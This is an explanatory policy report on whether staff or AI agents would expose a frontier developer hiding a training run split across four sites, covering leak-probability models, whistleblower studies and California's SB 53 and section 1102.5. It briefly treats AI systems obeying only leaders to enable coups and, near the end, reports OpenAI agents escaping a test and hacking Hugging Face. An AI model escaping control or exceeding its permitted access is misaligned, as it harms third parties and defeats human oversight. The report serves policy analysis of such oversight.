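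As a rough test, suppose agents halved the number of engineers and central operators. In the central case, that row would fall from 30 people to 15, and the total from 53 to 38. If agents replaced everyone in that row, 23 people would remain, nine of whom would know the purpose. The second case is extreme, but Scher considers it possible that AI systems will eventually do all AI research and development.

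Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain that leaders who want to do something illegal usually need help from other people, who can refuse or report it. AI systems that obey only the leaders would remove that obstacle. The paper is about seizing political power, which is far more serious than reporting an inaccurate compute figure, but the same reasoning applies to a hidden run. Agents are also easier to supervise than people, because a company can record everything an agent does, decide what it can read and erase its working memory afterwards.

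Baker and colleagues expect that organisations would still have human leaders, staff who build and maintain data centres, and perhaps people who oversee how AI systems are used. But the leaders would be unlikely to give evidence against themselves, and most technicians see only part of the run. Agents are most likely to replace the engineers who know how the run is laid out but had no say in the decision to hide it, and those engineers are probably the most useful witnesses for a regulator.

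AI agents might take over employees' role in reporting violations as well as their work. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring that AI agents doing engineering work be trained to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules that AI systems follow the law, and that those doing AI research refuse to help anyone get around security or build secret loyalties into AI systems. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires developers to train their agents to report breaches.

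One objection is that the company controls the agents and could remove this behaviour. Baker and colleagues reply that people would have to remove it, and that those people could then report what they had done. The possibility of a report helps only a little, because retraining an agent might take just two or three engineers, and a company that was already hiding a run could choose them from the people who knew its purpose.

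As with a human engineer, if an agent maintained the link between two sites, the work would look lawful to it unless it could read what the company had declared. An agent with access to both the compute records and the European notice could compare them faster than any employee, and might do so routinely. If it had access to only one of them, it would either miss the breach or report lawful runs, and regulators would soon ignore such reports.

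Logs may be more useful than reports in the near term. Agents normally work through written instructions, code and messages, which leave a more complete record than conversations between engineers. Scher notes that research often creates a paper trail anyway, and proposes that AI tools search developers' code, experiment logs and documents for signs of banned work. The tools would show inspectors only the relevant findings. The same search could show that four sites had sent their updates to one model. But the company holds the logs, and a regulator with no reason for suspicion is unlikely to ask for them.

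## How likely is it that one of them would speak?

If about 50 people know that a run is split, the chance that one of them exposes it within a year is perhaps 5% to 20%. This is a rough estimate, because researchers know much more about people who spoke up than about people who kept quiet.

### A simple model

Suppose that N people know about the run, and that each has the same probability p of reporting it in any given year, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them stay silent for t years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself Nt times, so the chance of at least one report is

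$$1 - (1 - p)^{N t}$$

For one year, this gives:

| People who know (N) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

The rows correspond roughly to the people who know the purpose, everyone who knows at least the layout, and a wider group that includes many who see a part. The number of people alone doesn't determine how likely a report is. With 50 people, a report can be very unlikely or almost certain, depending on p.

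The four-site run takes 90 days, so with 50 people and a p of 1%, the chance of a report before training ends is only 12%. A later report could still lead to a fine, but the company would already have its model.

### Why the real chance is probably lower

The model assumes that people decide independently, but the company chooses who knows, and it will prefer people it trusts. Many of them own shares in the company, so a report could cost them and their colleagues money. They also work closely together, so anyone who starts copying documents or asking odd questions about the European notice may attract attention.

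Loyalty lowers p for each person. But even if the average p is right, shared circumstances make a report from a large group less likely than the table suggests, because 300 people who trust the same managers may all stay silent for the same reason. Suppose that p is 0.1% at the half of companies where staff trust the management and 1.9% at the other half, so that the average is still 1%. For 300 people, the chance of a report is 26% at the trusting companies and nearly 100% at the others. The average is 63%, compared with 95% if p is 1% at every company. For 10 people, the average chance hardly changes.

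Colleagues can also encourage each other to speak. A report is more credible when several people can confirm it, but one of them still has to speak first.

### An attempt to measure p

The best-known estimate of p comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. Grimes wanted to show that a faked Moon landing, for example, would have involved too many people to stay secret. His formula for the chance L that a secret has come out after t years is slightly different from the one above:

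$$L = 1 - e^{-t\,(1 - (1 - p)^N)}$$

Grimes's formula treats the yearly chance of at least one leak as if it were the average number of leaks per year. That average can't exceed one, so L can't exceed 63% in the first year, however many people know. The two formulas nearly agree for small groups with a low p. For 300 people and a p of 1%, the simple formula gives 95% and Grimes's gives 61%.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. For each one, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time it came out, and calculated the lowest p that would produce this.

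| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a US internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

If these values are right, employees are very unlikely to expose a split run. Even the highest value gives a group of 50 only about a 1% chance of exposure in a year. Using the lowest, Grimes calculated that 125 people could keep a secret for a century with a 5% chance of exposure. The paper's case that conspiracies get exposed applies only to groups of thousands, though news coverage presented it as proof about conspiracies in general.

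However, Grimes chose his inputs to make p as low as possible. For PRISM he counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency, though he accepted that far fewer would have known about it. For the FBI he counted 500 forensic staff, while only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Using 28 in his method raises p to 0.44%, which would give a group of 50 about a 20% chance of exposure in a year. The scandal went beyond hair analysis, so the right number is probably between 28 and 500.

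Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out. Nobody can list the secrets that held, but leaving them out makes the estimate of p too high. Counting whole agencies makes it too low, and it is hard to know which error is larger.

Hagen also builds on a critique by M Dentith, who pointed out that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in what they exposed. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, worked in the FBI's laboratory but had no role in the fraud he found there. In a split run, the equivalent would be an engineer who comes across a false declaration, rather than the lawyer who wrote it.

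The paper also contained an error. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), posted in the journal's comments, pointed out that some curves for groups that shrink over time showed the chance of exposure falling, as if a secret could become unexposed. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equations, and the results for groups of constant size did not change. A more serious complaint in the same comment thread was that three cases cannot give a general value for p when one result is more than 50 times either of the others. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the lowest of the three values, so it adds no new evidence about p.

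### What whistleblowers have in common

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines who speaks and why. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they read interviews, news reports and academic work for 90 minutes to three hours and recorded 58 facts. They give many results as ranges because the sources didn't always settle the answer.

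At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a partly moral motive. At least a third also held a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive, though few could have claimed a reward. Moral motives are easy to invent afterwards, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and looked at the incentives of colleagues who had stayed silent. Even with these checks, a whistleblower's reasons are hard to establish from press reports.

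Employees might be less likely to report a split run than other kinds of wrongdoing, because a false compute figure has no obvious victim. An engineer has a strong moral reason to report it if they think the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but almost none if they think the threshold is a bureaucratic nuisance.

Employers or others retaliated against most of these people (57–67%) for speaking, most often through harassment or dismissal, and the careers of 43–57% suffered. Before they spoke, at least 43% had to overcome a fear of retaliation, at least 47% faced social pressure, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they said. The true shares could be much higher, because the evidence on these obstacles was thin.

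At least 67% made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. This is a reason to distrust the simple model over long periods, because it assumes people are as likely to speak in their tenth year as in their first. If most people who speak do so early, a company that gets through the first year or two without a report is less likely to face one later than the formula implies.

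Even a quick report may not reach a regulator quickly. Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside their own organisation, although at least 83% eventually went outside it. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 before the FBI scandal became public. If an engineer first takes a concern about a split run to a manager, the company has time to find an explanation or finish training.

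At least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing, and only 20–33% had taken part in it. Few people on a split run would, like most of these whistleblowers, know about the breach without being responsible for it, which suggests that exposure is less likely. In the central estimate, nine people know the run's purpose, but most of them helped to plan or hide the breach. The other 44 mostly have nothing to hide, but they don't know that anything is wrong.

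These cases cannot provide a value for p, because somebody spoke in all of them. They are also famous, which probably explains why only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity. Beri and Baker acknowledge both problems.

### Frauds that stayed hidden

Corporate fraud offers better evidence, because economists have estimated how much of it never comes to light. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news items per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. This wasn't always the person the press called the whistleblower. For the energy company Enron, they credited a regional edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as the whistleblower.

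Employees exposed 17% of the frauds. The media and regulators outside the financial markets exposed 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, only 7%. Dyck and colleagues argue that employees expose more frauds because they learn about them in their normal work, while outsiders have to search for them. The employees' share was much higher in healthcare, where they could more often earn a reward.

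Many employees in this study also suffered for speaking up. Employees kept their names out of 45% of the cases they exposed. Of those whose names were public, 82% said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, gave employees new protection, but the study found no evidence that it led them to expose more fraud.

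A later study, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), estimates how many frauds are never exposed. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which left Andersen's former clients with new auditors and a suspicious press, so frauds they had already begun were more likely to come to light. Comparing how often this happened at those companies and at others suggests that about a third of frauds are exposed in normal times (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier studies support. Even the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds, so the true share is probably below a third.

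If a third of frauds come to light and employees expose 17% of those, then employees expose about 6% of all frauds. This estimate is rough because the two studies measure fraud differently. It may also be too low, since some employees could have secretly tipped off a reporter or a regulator. If they had done so in every case that Dyck and colleagues credited to the media or to regulators outside the financial markets, the figure would be about 14%.

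Turning 6% into a value of p requires guessing how many people knew and for how long. If 10 people knew about a typical fraud for two years, p is about 0.3%. If 50 people knew, it is about 0.06%. Both values are well below the 1% in the middle of the table.

Most of these frauds involved finance, whereas a split run is mostly engineering. Volkswagen's emissions cheating is a closer comparison because engineers had to build the deception and keep it working. From 2008, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Outside researchers, from West Virginia University, uncovered the problem. They reported in 2014 that the cars polluted far more on the road, and regulators then pressed Volkswagen for an explanation. In August 2015 an employee told Californian officials about the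 software, against instructions from superiors.

No Volkswagen employee is publicly known to have told regulators before the road tests. If 50 people had known for five years and each had a p of 1%, the chance of them all staying silent would have been only 8%. This is a single case, and the 50 is an assumption, but the silence is another reason to think that p is below 1%. The case also suggests that people find it easier to talk once an outsider is asking the right questions.

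The 5% to 20% range for a group of 50 comes from values of p between 0.1% and 0.44%. The upper end is the FBI figure recalculated with 28 people. The lower end is close to the fraud estimates but slightly higher, because outsiders see so little of a training run. Auditors, analysts and reporters often expose a fraud before any employee does, whereas the staff on a split run would usually have more time to decide whether to speak.

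### Are AI staff more likely to talk?

AI company employees have disclosed a lot in recent years, which might justify a higher p. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) helps people in the industry raise concerns. Its *Anonymous Sources* describes 16 disclosures related to AI safety between March 2025 and February 2026. The number of people behind each ranged from one to more than 30, and most of the disclosures went to journalists.

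In some of these disclosures, staff told reporters about testing, misleading claims and computing infrastructure, the kind of information that would expose a split run. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing said the company had cut it from months to days and had tested earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released. Engineers at Meta said the company had submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model to public benchmarks. Three people directly involved in Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, said it had completed no data-centre deals six months after its announcement.

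Press reports can also lead to official action. After an employee gave Reuters a Meta policy that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. Unlike a reporter, a regulator who reads such a story might be able to demand a company's chip records.

The collection doesn't show that AI companies can't keep secrets, because it contains only secrets that came out, as do Grimes's three cases. Some of the sources were government officials rather than AI company staff, and AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts. Many of the stories also concerned products already in public use, which gave reporters a reason to look for sources that a hidden training run might not give them.

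AIWI's *Case Studies* adds six named cases, including Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Frances Haugen of Facebook. None of the 22 cases is about a false compute figure. Most of the named whistleblowers first raised their concerns inside the company and went outside when that failed. AIWI concludes that internal channels are often inadequate or of unclear value. If employees agree, some will go straight to a reporter or regulator, and others will decide there is no point in speaking.

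Companies are also getting better at finding leakers. According to one of AIWI's anonymous cases, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could search the company's messages, emails and documents. The team gave it news articles, and it looked for employees who had had access to the leaked information. Such a tool would be especially effective for a split run, because the company would start with a list of about 50 suspects, or 18 if it had kept the group small. An employee who understood this might decide not to risk it. (The existence of the tool became public through a leak, however, so it doesn't deter everyone.)

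On balance, the evidence from AI companies suggests a likelihood in the upper half of the 5% to 20% range. Staff there seem unusually willing to talk about safety, but a hidden run would involve a small, carefully chosen group, most of whom would not know that the company had broken a rule.

### Regular meetings with inspectors

A whistleblower normally has to take the initiative, find someone to talk to and hope that the employer doesn't notice. Baker and colleagues propose regular private visits to inspectors, which would remove most of these obstacles because everyone would have to attend. The visits would also help employees whose employer monitors their phones and computers, since encrypted messages offer little protection if someone else can see the screen.

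Suppose that, after reading the company's declaration, each of the 44 people who know only the layout had a 5% chance of telling the inspectors that the compute figure was wrong. The chance that at least one of them would do so is 90%. If all 53 people who knew the layout or the purpose attended for an hour every three months, the visits would take only about 212 working hours a year.

The company could send the wrong people, or leave out those most likely to object. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check publications and social media to see who works on what, test whether the people sent have the knowledge their jobs require, and compare the number of staff in each role with what is normal. Anyone sent under a false identity could also reveal the deception. These checks would work better for well-known researchers than for technicians, who rarely publish.

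Inspectors could also interview employees instead of waiting for them to come forward. An engineer who has to invent a reason for the traffic between four sites may contradict a colleague's account. To protect trade secrets, the company and the inspectors would agree in advance which questions are allowed. That would limit how far an inspector could pursue a suspicious answer and give the company a chance to rehearse answers with its employees.

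None of this works well when the group is small and loyal. In the low estimate, only 13 people know the layout without knowing the purpose. If each has a 5% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 49%. If the company has chosen loyal people and each has a 1% chance, it falls to 12%. Baker and colleagues suggest training, hiring practices and a stronger safety culture to make employees more willing to report, but they are not sure this would be enough against a determined company.

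## What does California law protect?

California protects an employee who reports a suspected breach of law to a government agency, or to someone in the company with authority over the problem. Since January 2026 it has also protected some AI company staff who report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. These protections would give little help to most of the 50 or so people who know about a split run, because they know of nothing unlawful and have no evidence that the model is dangerous.

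### The general law and the AI law

Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which the legal website FindLaw reproduces in full, applies in every industry. It bars employers from punishing an employee for giving information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule.

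An employer also may not punish people because it believes they have made such a report or might make one. This would protect an engineer whom the company wrongly suspects of writing to the attorney general. Employees may refuse to take part in unlawful activity, so a policy officer could decline to draft a misleading statement about the company's safety framework.

SB 53 added a chapter to the Labor Code, starting at section 1107, for frontier developers. LawAI, a research institute, notes that a new law protecting only AI employees who report legal violations would have been largely redundant, because section 1102.5 already covered them. SB 53's main addition is that it also protects some employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" when they know of no violation.

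Only covered employees have this right. SB 53 defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include model theft that leads to injury or property damage, loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

It is unclear how many people that definition includes, and a court may have to decide. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that it probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, and perhaps everyone in information security, since they protect models from theft. A narrow reading might include only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risk.

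The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, which has the same limits as elsewhere in SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute to this harm in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
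- escaping the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a person falls outside the definition, however large. A model that endangers hundreds of people through separate incidents might also fall outside it.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter is broader than the rest of the law in one respect. It covers dangers from any foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An employee who reports a danger therefore doesn't have to show that the model itself took more than 10^26 operations to train. But the company has to be a frontier developer, meaning it has trained, or started training, a model of that size. If the hidden run is the company's first that large, an employee might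 have to prove the run's size to claim SB 53's protection.

### What "reasonable cause" demands

Employees do not have to prove that they are right. They need "reasonable cause to believe", a standard that LawAI considers generally favourable to whistleblowers. It requires facts that would lead a reasonable person to suspect a violation of an actual rule, so a feeling that the company is oddly secretive would probably not be enough.

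The easiest breach to show in a split run is a false compute figure in the notice to the European Commission. But section 1102.5 covers violations of local, state and federal law, and SB 53's chapter covers violations of California's own rules for frontier developers. An employee in California who reported only the false European notice would probably have no protection under either, unless the same facts also showed a breach of American law.

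California doesn't require companies to report training compute to the state, so employees have less to compare. Whether an employee can identify a breach depends largely on whether the company has released the model.

If the company has released the model, there should be a transparency report on its website. Suppose an engineer knows that 52,000 chips ran for 90 days to train a model that customers can now buy, and finds no such report. The engineer can calculate the training compute, compare it with the 10^26 threshold and point to the missing report, which looks like reasonable cause.

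If the company keeps the model for internal use, the engineer cannot point to a missing report. The company's safety framework must still cover the model, but SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's approach to risk, not to list its models, so a framework that leaves one out can look complete. The engineer would need to know that the company had skipped a test it had promised. The company sends summaries of internal risk confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so few employees would see them.

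SB 53 also gives the company a defence if it made a misleading statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. An employee who reports such a statement on reasonable suspicion could still be protected, even if the company turns out to have made an honest mistake.

### A network engineer who knows only the layout

Suppose a network engineer in California maintains the links between the four sites. The engineer's employer is a large frontier developer that has declared other models. The engineer knows that one model is training at all four sites, but doesn't know its size or what the company has told anyone about it.

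The engineer is probably not a covered employee, although one who also handles security might be. Otherwise, the engineer would have to rely on section 1102.5, which would allow a report to a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, or any government agency, including the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services. But "We are training one model at four sites" describes something lawful, so the section would probably not protect that report.

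The engineer could gain reasonable cause for a report by learning more. The number of chips and the length of the run would show whether the model had passed the threshold. If the model had been released, the engineer could then look for its transparency report. If it had not, the engineer would have to ask the safety team whether anyone had tested it, which could attract attention. The company could dismiss the engineer at that stage, before the engineer had reasonable cause, and a court might find that the general law did not apply.

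Section 1102.5 also does not apply to an employer's action against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. The number of chips in a run and the way they are connected could well be trade secrets. Read literally, this exception could let the company punish an engineer for handing over the records that prove the breach. An engineer who described the breach without copying any files would probably take a smaller risk, but would also give investigators less evidence. SB 53's section has no trade-secret exception, which helps covered employees even when they report an ordinary violation.

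A similar exception covers communications between lawyers and their clients. In the central estimate, nine people know the purpose, and two of them are legal or policy staff. These two may have the best evidence of what the company declared and why, but the general law might not protect a lawyer who disclosed legal advice.

### A safety researcher who knows the purpose

A safety researcher who knows that the company split the run to avoid the rules is in a much stronger position and is probably a covered employee. If the researcher knows that managers kept the model out of the tests in the company's framework, that is a suspected violation of SB 53, and both SB 53 and the general law protect reporting it.

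Under SB 53, the researcher may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The Office of Emergency Services is not on SB 53's list, but it is a government agency, so the general law protects a researcher who reports a violation to it. If the researcher reported a danger that involved no violation, SB 53 would protect a report to the attorney general but apparently not one to the Office of Emergency Services.

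Reporting a danger is also harder than it may look, since size alone does not make a model trained with 2×10^26 operations a catastrophic risk. The researcher would need some evidence of what the model could do, such as a test in which it gave expert-level help with a biological weapon. That evidence may not exist if the company never tested the model, although the missing tests would help the researcher show a violation.

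The company can avoid having a witness covered by SB 53 by keeping safety staff out of the project. The people the law protects best are among those a company hiding a run would most want to keep uninformed. The nine people estimated earlier to know the run's purpose are executives, legal and policy staff, and research leads. Possibly none of them manages safety incidents, so the group might include no covered employees.

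### A contractor at a data centre

Early versions of SB 53 protected contractors. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote shortly before the bill passed, lists the removal of contractors among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. A technician who replaces chips for an outside firm would not normally be responsible for managing safety incidents anyway.

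Lawyers disagree about whether the general law covers contractors. LawAI says it does not, though it thinks some who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue that they are employees. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, from the employers' law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers to consider whether their contractors' practices comply, because California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies responsible for the same worker.

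Guidance from CSUDH, a state university, quotes a definition of an employee that includes "any person employed by an employer, private or public". A technician on a staffing firm's payroll is an employee of that firm. Section 1102.5 also applies to "client employers", which are roughly businesses that get workers from a labour contractor for their usual work. If an AI developer told the staffing firm to remove a technician who had reported a violation, the technician might have a claim against both companies. A self-employed consultant would have a much weaker case. A developer that only rents computers from a cloud company may not be the technician's client employer, but the cloud company would still have to obey section 1102.5. The reported violation doesn't have to be the employer's own.

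Even with full protection as an employee, this technician has little to report. One site's share of the run is only half of California's threshold, and nothing at the site shows that three other sites are training the same model. The share exceeds the European threshold, but that doesn't help under section 1102.5. If the site is in Texas, California's Labor Code probably won't apply to the technician.

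| Person | Which law could apply | Protected recipients | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network engineer who knows the layout | Section 1102.5 | Manager, colleague with authority, any government agency | Little protection without evidence of a breach |
| Safety researcher who knows the purpose | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | The same for a breach; a shorter list for a danger without one | Strong protection for reporting a breach, weaker for reporting a danger |
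| Data-centre technician working for a contractor | Section 1102.5, if an employee in California | Manager, colleague with authority, any government agency | Little protection, because one site shows no breach |

### The anonymous channel inside the company

Section 1107.1 (also on FindLaw) requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations internally. Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused in a report.

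LawAI argues that everyone, covered or not, should have legal protection when using the channel to report a violation, because the people who run it have authority to investigate. It is unclear whether companies will let everyone use it. A covered employee needs only good faith to submit a report, but must have reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them.

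The company might easily find out who wrote an anonymous report. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid an employer to look for the author. If only a handful of covered employees know about a split run, the details in the report would identify the author.

The rule about accused officers would also work badly here, because the people who approved the split are likely to be among the company's officers. A researcher can keep the report from reaching them through this process by naming them, but might send it straight to them without knowing who made the decision. The company has to tell its directors only once a quarter, so if a run lasts 90 days, they might not hear about the report until training had finished.

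### What an employee could win

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Under both laws, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. Suppose a researcher reports to the attorney general, and a month later the company dismisses the researcher and blames a reorganisation. The company would need convincing proof that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway, such as a plan that predated the report.

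This is easier for employees than the method some courts used before 2022. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a law firm's guide for employers, the California Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* that the state's own standard applies to section 1102.5, rather than a framework the US Supreme Court set out in 1973.

A 2023 amendment, SB 497, created a presumption of retaliation when punishment closely follows a protected report, according to Kyle Smith's (2026) guide to the state's whistleblower law. The presumption covers punishment within 90 days of the report, and the employer can rebut it. The Legislature put the rule in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers retaliation for conduct that section 1102.5 protects, rather than in section 1102.5 itself. Section 98.6 does not name the chapter that SB 53 later created, so employees who report a danger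 but no violation of law may not benefit from the presumption.

SB 53 also lets a covered employee ask for an injunction, a court order that could, for example, stop a dismissal while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. When deciding whether a temporary order is just, it must consider whether retaliation would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. An injunction could matter more than money to a researcher who wants to keep working in the field, since a lawsuit can take years.

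Employees who win can recover their lawyers' fees. Smith thinks this change, which took effect in 2021, made many good claims under the general law worth bringing. An employer may also have to give the employee their job back and pay lost wages, according to Foothill College's *Whistleblower Posting Notice*, a notice to the college's staff about section 1102.5.

The civil penalty is much smaller than these remedies. Under section 1102.5, it is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, and it goes to the employee. The four-site run costs about $225 million, or 22,500 times as much. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million cover failures such as not publishing a document or not reporting an incident, but not retaliation. LawAI reasonably concludes that $10,000 will not deter a large developer but that a lawsuit for damages might. An AI researcher's lost salary and shares could be worth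 far more than the penalty.

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that SB 53 does not spell out back pay, compensation for other harm or punitive damages, and that it lets companies require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers, however, read the law as allowing covered employees to seek damages for any harm they suffer. This uncertainty about damages matters most to someone who reports a danger that doesn't involve a violation, because anyone who reports a violation can also use section 1102.5, under which damages are well established. Luskin also mentions a claim for wrongful discharge, which California courts allow when a dismissal goes against public policy.

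### Reports to the press

Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects a report to a journalist. Both list who an employee may inform, and the press is not on either list. LawAI notes that there is no explicit protection for public disclosure, even when the danger is extreme and imminent.

These sections don't cover disclosures to journalists, which seem to be the most common kind among AI employees, since they make up most of the 16 disclosures in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*. An engineer who told only a reporter about a split run could lose their job and have no claim under these sections, even if everything in the story was true. An engineer who told both the attorney general and a reporter would still be protected for the official report, but the company could argue that it dismissed them for talking to the press. The company would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and a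 published article naming the engineer would help it do so.

Employees who report through the attorney general's whistleblower hotline get some privacy. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. LawAI and Luskin both reasonably criticise the lack of stronger confidentiality guarantees. The attorney general may pass these reports to other parts of the state government or to federal authorities. Before doing so, officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the law does not list the risk to the employee.

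### Is the law too narrow?

Supporters emphasise how much more employees can now report. Before SB 53, a false statement about a company's safety framework might have broken no law, and an employee who reported it might have had no protection. LawAI considers this wider range the law's major success. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that the law was the first he knew of to protect reports of unsafe practices that may be legal. The Public Press replied that aviation, car and railway laws had protected such reports for years and also covered contractors.

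Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower final version to the same outlet. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that AI companies had a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets. That would be a good argument against protecting leaks to the press, but it is less convincing against protecting reports to the attorney general, because SB 53 already keeps covered employees' reports out of public records and tells officials to consider trade secrets before sharing them.

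Most of the criticism concerns who has protection and how serious a danger must be. The Public Press wrote that the law leaves out thousands of low- and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers and outside partners, and argued that many well-known AI whistleblowers would not have qualified. An advocate whom it quoted said that employees would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk could cause so much damage. Both criticisms go a little too far. All employees can report violations of SB 53 under the general law, and covered employees need only reasonable cause to believe that there is a danger. The outlet also described SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs, but the law explicitly protects reports of danger. (Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but their role is to define which employees are covered.)

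The crystal-ball criticism is still partly right, because it is hard to have reasonable cause to believe something so specific. A researcher who thinks a model might kill 30 people has nothing to report under the catastrophic-risk rule, and one who thinks it might help someone build a biological weapon has to estimate the likely number of victims.

Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, argue that the law places too much responsibility on employees, who may have to risk their careers to report dangers that companies should have to disclose themselves. Late amendments also removed protection for outside organisations that evaluate models, so a confidentiality agreement could stop an evaluator from warning the state. Ganz and Koch doubt that officials would understand a technical report, and cite an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees in which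 every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The figure deserves some caution because Koch founded AIWI and the article does not give the number of respondents. Still, an employee who expects the state to do nothing has less reason to risk reporting.

They hope that good implementation could fix some of this, with the Office of Emergency Services demanding detailed risk assessments and the attorney general hiring AI experts. The attorney general had already announced plans to hire one. Expecting detailed assessments seems optimistic, because SB 53 requires the office to set up a way for companies to submit summaries but gives it no clear power to decide what the summaries must contain. LawAI also points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger if the company has broken no law.

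For a split run, the limits on covered employees and catastrophic risk matter less than the weakness of the company's reporting duties. Any employee can report a violation, but most who know about the run can't identify one. If California made developers publish compute figures that staff could check, section 1102.5 would protect anyone who reported a false figure, without any change to the whistleblower rules.

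### The position in December 2026

SB 53's protections took effect on 1 January 2026. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, named Google and OpenAI as examples of companies whose employees would gain them. But LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. The number has probably grown since, as companies have trained bigger models. SB 53 does not create a public register, and a company's status depends on compute figures that it need not report, so some employees can't be sure whether their employer is covered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report on how California should implement the law, still listed the choice of companies among the early decisions that would shape it.

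The best-known test of SB 53 in its first year concerned incident reports. OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. If OpenAI had no duty to report the hack to the state, an employee who reported that it hadn't done so would not have been reporting a violation of SB 53. OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

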